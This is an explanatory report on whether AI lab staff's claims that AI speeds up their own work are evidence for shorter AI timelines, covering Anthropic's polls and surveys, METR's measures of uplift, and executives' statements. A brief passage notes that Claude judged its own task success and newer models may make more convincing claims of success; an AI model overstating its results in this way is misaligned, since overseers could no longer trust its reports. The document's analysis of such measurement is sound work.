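# AI lab researchers' reports that AI speeds up their own work, as evidence about AI timelines

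## What the claim is and the steps it depends on

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their staff now use those models to help build the next ones, and many say the work goes much faster as a result. Some forecasters treat these reports as evidence about AI timelines. An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities over a range of dates. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. These forecasters reason that if AI already speeds up the people who build AI, better AI should come sooner than the past pace suggests, and should then speed them up again.

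Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how AI help with coding has changed. Between 2023 and 2025, people asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. They then began using coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. By mid-2026, an engineer could give an agent hours of work, and the agent could pass parts of it to other agents.

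The same essay reports that in March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. The estimate covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases, but it still finds the overall claim plausible.

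The size of the speedup can greatly affect a timeline forecast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, the author thinks a true fourfold gain is very unlikely, but would "radically shorten" their own timelines if they learned it was real.

### Why insiders might know more

Staff at a frontier lab use a model before anyone outside can. By April 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, according to its system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and risks). That month the company publicly released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). An outsider who tried Opus 4.7 to check the poll was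 therefore testing the wrong model. Redwood Research called Anthropic's published statements about the speedup roughly the only direct public evidence on the question, because any other estimate had to extrapolate from older models.

Insiders also see how research is done. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do on a fixed set of problems. Anthropic argues that they cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from within the companies can. Members of a research team know how much of last week they spent writing code, waiting for experiments to finish, and arguing over what an odd result meant. Some of this knowledge is never published. To find out how far AI had contributed to the advances behind Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people who had made those advances. It wrote in the system card that the interviews were its most direct evidence, but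 also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic committed in May 2026 to publishing detailed information about how AI tools have sped up its own work. But the labs also sell these tools, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) noted that the people building the technology tend to expect artificial general intelligence sooner than others do. Some at Anthropic and OpenAI named 2027 or 2028, while an aggregate of prediction platforms gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. A report from inside a lab can reflect that expectation as well as what its author has observed.

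### Three measures of speedup

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent for a dashboard that displays her experiment results. The work takes an hour with the agent and would have taken her a week by hand, but nobody needed the dashboard and nobody opens it again.

Speed uplift is how many times faster a given task goes with AI than without it. For the dashboard it is about 40, because the work took one hour instead of a forty-hour week. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it, after they change which tasks they do. The dashboard doesn't raise value uplift and may lower it slightly, since the hour could have gone to something useful. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would if researchers had no AI help. The dashboard doesn't raise it, because it doesn't make any model improve sooner.

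A small amount of low-value work that AI speeds up greatly can produce a large reported speedup. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI, and does everything else at the usual speed. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. That person can honestly report a speedup of nearly four times, although the whole gain comes from one unimportant website.

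Even speed uplift has no single value, because it depends on which list of tasks is timed. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, so the engineer now completes four documents and eight pull requests a day instead of four of each. The old list of tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new list would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. Value uplift lies between the two. It is about 1.41 if the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests.

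The gap widens quickly as AI gets better at one of the tasks. METR's second case has the same engineer and the same formula for value, but a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

| | Pull requests 2× faster | Pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value uplift | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed uplift on the new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

Timing the old tasks understates how much AI helps the engineer, because it leaves out the gain from moving toward work that AI does well. Timing the new tasks overstates it, because it counts the hours that work would have taken by hand, though nobody would have done it without AI. The dashboard is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. The ordering in the table assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. METR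 warns that the ordering can reverse when they don't.

A claim of "4x" could refer to any of these quantities. Redwood Research describes a demanding version, which amounts to value uplift for a whole company. In this version, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who all work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A company has gained much less if its staff would just need four times as long to repeat last week's tasks without AI.

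*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the clearest definition of the progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of research without AI that would equal one week with it. This definition counts only better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computing power, and excludes gains from using more computing power. The system card for Mythos Preview refers to a broader "overall progress multiplier", and the two can differ a good deal for the same lab in the same month.

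### Four steps from a felt speedup to an earlier date

The timeline argument needs four things to be true:

1. The speedup that lab staff feel is real.
2. It holds for research as well as for coding.
3. Faster research makes AI progress faster.
4. Faster progress brings the arrival of transformative AI forward.

Any one of these steps can fail, wholly or partly, while the others hold. Partial failures can reduce a large speedup estimate at the start of the argument to a modest one by the end.

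Researchers who say AI sped up their work are guessing how long the same work would have taken without it. The perception gap is the difference between the speedup people believe they got and the measured one, and it can be large enough that they mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In an essay on how much Anthropic's researchers gain from AI, Kwa (2026) recalls that developers in an early 2025 METR trial made this mistake.

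Even if AI speeds up coding, it may not speed up research much. Anthropic divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). If a researcher codes for half of a forty-hour week and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, 2 for the coding and 20 for everything else, so the researcher is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even instant coding would only raise that to 2. The other half of the week is a bottleneck, a part of a process that has not sped up and therefore limits the speed of the whole. AI may help with that half too, but a report about coding is not evidence that it does.

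The next step is from faster researchers to faster AI progress. Experiments run on expensive chips, and a lab does not get four times as many chips when its staff work four times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that much of the research cycle is spent waiting for experiments to run and discussing what they mean, which faster coding barely speeds up. Anthropic notes in the system card that promising ideas also need testing at large scale before a lab can rely on them. And some of the improvement from one model to the next comes from using more computing power for training, which faster researchers do not provide.

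Finally, even if AI progress really is faster, this changes a forecaster's predicted date only if they had not already allowed for it. Someone who expected in 2024 that AI would be speeding up research by about this much in 2026 learns little from hearing that it does. The date also depends on how much progress is still needed. Anthropic concedes that scaling up data and computing power might not produce the judgment of a great researcher. In that case the field would need a new idea, and the present pace is a poor guide to when someone will have it.

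The reports can also support shorter timelines through a more direct argument that depends little on how much AI speeds up progress. In the Redwood Research post, the writer says a true fourfold gain would shorten their timelines, almost entirely because it would show that today's models are closer to automating AI research than they had thought, and only slightly because of the faster progress that would follow. In this argument, a shortage of chips matters less, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the speedup is real and extends beyond coding.

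### Surveys, work records and randomized trials

Surveys record how much people believe AI helps them, and people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap, can reach staff who use unreleased models, and can cover value as well as speed.

Work records, such as the amount of merged code (code accepted into a company's shared codebase), show what people produced and don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. But Kwa notes that AI may write more lines to do the same job. Epoch AI, a research institute, had language models judge how long each code change would have taken by hand. It treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

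A randomized trial assigns AI to tasks or people at random, so a difference in outcome between the two groups can be attributed to AI rather than to the kind of person or task that attracts it. This is the strongest of the three methods for finding out whether a speedup is real, but it covers only the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR (2026) found that developers who refuse to work without AI don't take part, and that those who do take part withhold the tasks they least want to do without it.

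None of these methods measures AI progress directly. METR says of its own survey that even an accurate figure for each person's value uplift would be only a proxy for how much faster AI capabilities advance, because a lab can also reorganize itself around AI, and AI agents can contribute their own research.

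## What lab researchers and leaders say about their own work

People at frontier labs sometimes describe a particular bug or a bad day in detail that survey answers leave out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes, with permission, remarks that employees made in internal discussions. The remarks reflect the employees' own views as of May 2026.

One employee had begun relying heavily on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, about a year earlier and hadn't written any code for about five months. This shows that Claude writes the employee's code, but not how much more the employee gets done. A bolder claim was that people now have the ideas and the models "implement, test and evaluate them" roughly ten times faster than before. That speedup would apply only to the part of research that comes after the idea. Another employee let Claude work for a day or two with little help, and would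 have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced the same results.

### Two jobs that Claude did

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, because fixing other people's bugs requires keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind.

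Four years is about 1,000 working days, or a day and a quarter for each fix, so the estimate isn't absurd. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would have done without Claude. They are therefore a Cadillac task in METR's sense, and the four-year figure probably overstates their value. The essay also doesn't report how many hours the engineer spent supervising, so readers can't calculate a speed uplift.

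The second job would have had to be done even without AI. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train models. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour workdays, that is 8 to 12 times faster.

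This case is better evidence than the 800 fixes because Claude had to find out what was wrong, which takes more than typing code quickly. A fast answer may also have spared researchers some waiting. The effect on a person's total output depends on how often such crashes happen. If an engineer meets one in a quarter with 60 working days, and Claude saves two and a quarter days, the quarter's work goes about 4% faster.

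Anthropic also picked the case from among its successes. It offers the crash as an example of the most open-ended tasks, and another copy of Claude judged that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on such tasks in May 2026. The essay gives no similar detail about any session that did not clearly succeed.

### Where the work gets stuck

One employee said that on good days everything is so automated that nothing they do seems to matter. On other days "everything breaks", they don't understand why, and they realize they have lost track of their own work. Some of the time AI saves on good days may therefore be lost later to working out what happened. Someone who estimates their speedup on a good day could easily forget to subtract that time.

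Another employee missed the small favors that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favor, but each request is a lost chance to work with a person, and a count of finished tasks would not include that loss.

Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Outsiders would find this hard to learn, and it bears directly on whether faster coding leads to faster research, because code doesn't improve any model while it waits for review.

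### What the executives say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a much lower figure than his staff. In February 2026, in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep overtaking one another if coding models speed up AI research so much, since the lab with the best model should pull ahead and stay ahead. Amodei answered that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up". He said the figure had been perhaps 5% six months earlier, too little to notice, so any advantage was only beginning to grow. He added that competitors were using Anthropic's models too.

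Amodei didn't define "total factor". Economists use the phrase for output measured against all inputs, including equipment and labor, and he may have meant something similar. If so, his figure can be consistent with the poll a month later, in which the median researcher reported producing four times as much. For example, if AI makes a fifth of the work of building a model four times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole goes 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 1.18 times as fast, which is within Amodei's range.

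Patel also raised METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Amodei replied that within Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to spend time feeling productive without being productive, and that it could see the results in each new model. The argument from pressure is weak because the developers in the trial didn't know they were slower, and pressure to deliver doesn't correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. New models are better evidence of productivity, but they also depend on more chips and staff, so they can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

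In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that "everything is happening faster" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This much stronger language may reflect a real change since February, when he expected the speedup to keep growing to 25% and then 40%, but "drastically" can't be compared with a percentage.

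Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, was more careful. In a post of 5 November 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI made the company's research faster but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He was responding to an outside assessment by METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* reports that employees with Anthropic's best internal model had estimated they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. McCandlish gave no number, although he could see far more of the evidence than any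 one of those employees.

Leaders of rival labs have backed Amodei without adding much evidence. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had been discussing the matter for weeks, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Both men endorsed a slowdown, but neither said in his reply how much AI speeds up his own staff's work. All the detailed accounts above come from one company, and they may not hold for a lab with different tools or a more or less severe shortage of chips.

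Executives also make forecasts, which are easy to confuse with reports of what they have observed. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In June, in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, he said the company saw signs that progress would speed up in the coming years. Clark may be right, but these are conclusions about timelines, and treating them as further evidence for short timelines counts the observations behind them twice.

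### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei made a prediction that outsiders can at least partly check (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program was for, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

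Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The six months ended on 10 September 2025, and about a month later Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the most charitable reading, that he meant code at Anthropic. This check also rests partly on testimony, because it used Amodei's public statements and private conversations with employees. For the wider industry, AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* cites a figure from Microsoft.

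| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI | Was it 90% in time? |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the industry | Roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025 (AI Productivity) | Almost certainly not |
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research); over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic) | No |
| Merged code on particular Anthropic teams | Around 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 (Redwood Research) | Perhaps, on those teams |
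| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research) | Possibly |

Amodei's later statements made his prediction sound more accurate than it was. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". An Anthropic employee also gave the 90% figure at a conference. Anyone collecting testimony that autumn could have heard the same number from two insiders and taken it as confirmation, but the number was wrong by the ordinary definition, which counts merged code.

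The Redwood Research post expresses little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on simple questions of fact. It accepts specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people and procedures could stop a false one.

The prediction was still closer than many people expected. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes marking the date a year ahead in the expectation of a laugh, but says that when the date came, AI might well have been writing 90% of new lines of code. This was an impression, not a count. Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. After about fourteen months, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic had passed 80%, a figure the company considers conservative because its method misses some of Claude's work. At Anthropic, then, Amodei was right about the direction but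 too early by at least several months.

Even a correct prediction would not have meant engineers were ten times as productive. Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in a sense. Amodei agreed that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". The Redwood Research author guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. One reader of the post objected that developers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. That reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. The two disagree about how much the extra code is worth, which line counts don't measure.

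### Money, memory and missing evidence

The people making these claims have a lot of money at stake, since investors will pay more for a company whose product helps it build the next one. Anthropic published its June essay about a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected hype. In October, Fortune put the combined stake of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who include Amodei, Clark and McCandlish, at $200 billion.

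That is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make it false. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. The labs also have conflicting interests, because talk of AI that builds itself may attract investors but also invites regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because it would slow down rivals, which Anthropic denies. A sceptic can find a motive for almost any claim, high or low. Some people who have left Anthropic also worry about AI that builds itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, said the labs were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had less reason to advertise Anthropic, although someone who resigns in alarm isn't a typical employee.

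Selection effects are a more serious problem, because they can distort testimony even when everyone is honest. People are more likely to remember and repeat the story of the crash that Claude solved in two hours than one about an ordinary afternoon when the agent was no help. Suppose an engineer gives AI ten jobs that would each take a day by hand. One goes ten times faster and the other nine go no faster. The ten days of work now take 9.1 days, a speedup of about 1.1, but colleagues hear about the job that went ten times faster. Companies then choose which of these stories to publish, which adds a second round of selection.

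A lab can also withhold evidence that would put its researchers' reports in context. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right choice.

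In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above two plausible. In this case the withheld material did not make the public claim look worse, and discounting that claim as hype would have taken a reader further from what the company privately believed.

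## Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers

A survey avoids one weakness of these anecdotes, because everyone answers the same questions, including people with nothing remarkable to report. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them at length. It also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code, in February and August. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

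The best models at the time of the study were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the figures are too old to show how much AI helps the company now. But Anthropic published the questionnaire and described how it found its respondents, so outsiders can see what staff were asked and who chose to answer.

### Who took part and what Anthropic asked

About half of the respondents, 68 people, volunteered by answering a survey that Anthropic posted in several internal Slack channels. To get a broader mix, Anthropic also sent direct messages to five to ten people on each of 20 research and product teams. Of the 207 people it contacted this way, 64 (31%) replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded.

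The central question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Respondents could choose "I get less done than before", "No significant change" or one of six bands of improvement, from "I get 0-20% more done in the same time" to more than 100%.

These options make any average rough. They include six degrees of improvement but only one of decline, so someone Claude had slowed by half would give the same answer as someone it had slowed a little. The top band has no upper limit, and 14% of respondents chose it. If Anthropic counted each of them as getting 110% more done when the true figure was 200%, its average would be about 13 points too low.

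The question also leaves "more done" undefined. An engineer could get 50% more done by fixing thirty trivial bugs instead of twenty, or by finishing three important projects instead of two. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make the reported gain larger than the value uplift.

### A 50% gain, and the new work within it

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They estimated that the figures were 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anthropic describes both as having more than doubled, but the estimates imply that output rose by only a quarter, from 1.2 to 1.5 times what respondents would have produced without AI.

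People who used Claude more also reported larger gains. Using it more may have caused the larger gains, or they may have used it more because their work suited it. If their work explains the pattern, colleagues with less suitable work wouldn't gain as much by using Claude as often. Anthropic adds that the 50% figure roughly fits a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code.

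Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. This included useful but tedious work such as documentation and tests, nice-to-have projects such as interactive dashboards, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also found that 8.6% of the tasks in the transcripts were fixes for what it calls "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave alone.

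If Claude helps with 59% of the work, and 27% of that would not otherwise have been done, then about 16% of all the work is new. Someone who used to finish 100 tasks and now finishes 150 would have about 24 new ones among them. The other 126 are a gain of 26%, so new work makes up nearly half of the reported improvement. This correction is rough because it treats all respondents as one average person and all tasks as the same size. But if the new tasks are worth something, though less than the others, value uplift is somewhere between 1.26 and 1.5.

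Some of the new work may be worth more than the old. One backend engineer, who normally works on parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and said they could not have done it alone, "definitely not on time". A speedup figure has little meaning for a job that the person couldn't have done alone.

### Slightly less time, much more output

Respondents rated how Claude changed the time they spent and how much they produced on each of eleven kinds of task, such as debugging, testing and writing documentation. The scale ran from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". For almost every kind of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing much more.

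The two answers are compatible because they describe whole categories of work. Suppose an engineer used to spend five hours a week on debugging and fix ten bugs. With Claude, she spends four and a half hours and fixes fifteen. Her debugging time has fallen by only a tenth, but each bug now takes 18 minutes instead of 30. Nobody can do this calculation for the real respondents, because they chose words like "slight" and "significant" instead of giving amounts. Anthropic's examples of output volume were also easy to count, such as lines of code, documents and plots, and Anthropic acknowledged in the questionnaire that lines of code are an imperfect measure.

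The averages also include respondents who said they spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Many of them had to debug and clean up its code, and one described what happens "when I vibe code myself into a corner" (vibe coding means letting AI write code without following it closely). Others needed extra time to understand code they hadn't written. But the extra time was sometimes useful. One person kept going on problems they would previously have abandoned, and another tested their work more thoroughly and spent longer exploring unfamiliar code.

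Some of the benefits come from spending less time waiting, which people may not count as time spent on a task. One engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks. With Claude, the same process could become a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues giving feedback on the spot. The engineer presumably wasn't working on it for most of those two weeks, so an answer about working time could miss much of the improvement.

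Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved. They may have done more engineering, gone to more meetings, checked Claude's output or stopped work earlier. Later evidence suggests that managing AI takes up some of that time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same study found that "meta-work", which includes setting up and supervising agents, grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

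### The work people kept for themselves

More than half of the respondents to the 2025 survey said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to Claude. That was the lowest answer available, so this group includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Anthropic notes that people may have understood "fully delegate" differently. Some may have meant work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look.

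In the interviews, people said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, was separate from the rest of a project, or didn't need good code. They also gave it work that bored them. On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Getting rid of tedious work is a benefit, but it could also make a week feel more productive than it was.

The engineers were less likely to use Claude when explaining a task took longer than doing it. One rarely used it for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacked their extensive knowledge of how the team's code worked, and writing it all down often took longer than doing the task.

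People mainly kept the high-level thinking for themselves, including strategic choices and design decisions that depended on knowing the organization or on "taste", roughly a sense of which workable approach is the right one. Respondents reported the smallest gains in design and planning. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions among users generally, Anthropic similarly found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

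This matters because the second step of the timeline argument requires the speedup to extend from coding to research. Choosing an experiment is more like the work people kept than the work they handed over, because it depends on knowing what the team has already tried, and a poor choice may not become obvious for weeks. None of the survey's eleven tasks involved choosing experiments or interpreting their results. Anthropic asked whether each person's role was mainly research or engineering, but its headline averages combine the two. The 50% gain is therefore mostly evidence about coding and related tasks, even when a researcher reported it.

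Faster coding could still help research by reducing the need for good judgment. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of one faster car. The team that runs Claude's main training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. A team that can try ten ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one is best, as long as the lab has enough chips to run all ten.

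Checking Claude's work also takes judgment. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest. It took experience to see the problem. Several people worried that they were losing such experience because they no longer solved hard problems by hand. If they are right, some of the downsides of using Claude will appear later, and a question about current productivity can't measure them.

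### What the transcripts add

The transcripts show a clear change in how Anthropic's staff used Claude Code over six months, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how much Claude helped.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8 | 21.2 |
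| Messages from a person, average per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of transcripts that involve building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share that involve designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

One task near the February average was finding out why a Python program couldn't load one of its components. A typical task near the August average was building a caching system, which stores results so that a program needn't compute them again. People were giving Claude harder work and stepping in less often. The rise in planning also supports what some interviewees said, that the line between their own work and Claude's kept moving.

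None of these figures measures time saved. A longer run of actions may mean that Claude can do a bigger job, or that it got lost. The shares don't measure how much work people did, because Anthropic compared the makeup of samples from each period. Planning could have grown from 1% to 10% of the sample partly because people who used to plan in a chat window had moved to Claude Code. The transcripts start in February 2025, so they provide no check on what respondents remembered about August 2024.

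The trend continued after the survey. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks in internal use doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. If Claude overrates its success by a constant amount, the success rates are too high but the improvement is real, though some of it may not be real if newer models' claims of success are more convincing.

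### How far off the answers could be

The first item on the questionnaire was the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that employees who knew their answers weren't anonymous may have exaggerated how much the company's product helped them, which would make the 50% figure too high. The effect on answers to the delegation question is less clear. One interviewee felt they were coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job, and someone with that fear might not want to tell their employer that Claude could do most of their work.

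Respondents had to recall the year-earlier figures, which affects the reported growth more than the current gain. If people judged the tools of 2024 by the standards of 2025, they probably gave them too little credit, and the growth looks too large. If they assumed they had always worked much as they do now, the growth looks too small. Anthropic also asked about "Claude/other AI tools" for the earlier date but only about Claude for the present, which would make the growth look smaller. Anyone who had joined during the year had to describe a previous job, perhaps one where they had less access to AI.

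Selection bias probably inflates the 50% figure, though Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the bias runs. It says that people with strong opinions, positive or negative, may have been more likely to respond. If enthusiasts and critics both replied in large numbers, they could offset each other, leaving the average about right but the share of extreme answers too high. But heavy users reported larger gains, both in this survey and in METR's survey of technical workers. If heavy users were also more likely to respond to Anthropic's survey, the average is too high.

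The error could be large. Anthropic contacted 207 people directly, and 143 of them didn't reply. If the 64 who did reply had an average gain of 50% and the others averaged only 20%, the average for the whole group would be 29%. Nobody knows what the others would have said, and many may just have been too busy to reply.

A year later, Anthropic polled far more of its staff, surveying 1,334 of them between 9 and 12 August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of staff said tasks that suit AI took them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The larger sample makes it less likely that a few enthusiasts account for the result, but the staff were still estimating their own speed. Their answers also can't be compared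 with the 50% gain of 2025 to measure a year's growth, because they cover only tasks that AI does well, while the 2025 question covered all of a person's work.

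## Polls of lab staff in system cards, and what they ask

Anthropic also polls small groups of staff about particular models and publishes the answers in its system cards. It uses these polls to help judge whether a model could take over the work of all its research scientists and engineers, or could speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic has to make this judgment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A high number in these polls might please an investor, but it is awkward for Anthropic because it suggests that the model is close to a danger threshold.

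Anthropic once relied partly on automated research tasks for this judgment, since a model that failed them was clearly not ready to replace a researcher. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its models now do too well on these tasks for the scores to rule out that a model could replace one. It now relies more on what people notice when they use the model at work.

METR counted fewer than 20 people in Anthropic's survey for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results from 16 people, who reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. A gain of 100% means twice the output, so the answers range from 1.3 to 8 times the output. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran one poll about productivity and another about whether the model could replace a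 person.

| Poll | Who answered | What Anthropic asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | Mean 1.5× |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 people | Productivity uplift from the model | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 people on research teams | Output compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4× |
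| Mythos Preview, April 2026 card | 18 people | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 said it already could |

### A median and a geometric mean

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card describes the fourfold figure as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", while the company's June essay describes it as the median respondent's estimate. Both almost certainly refer to the same poll, because METR attributes the card's figure to a 130-person Slack poll, which matches the essay's sample.

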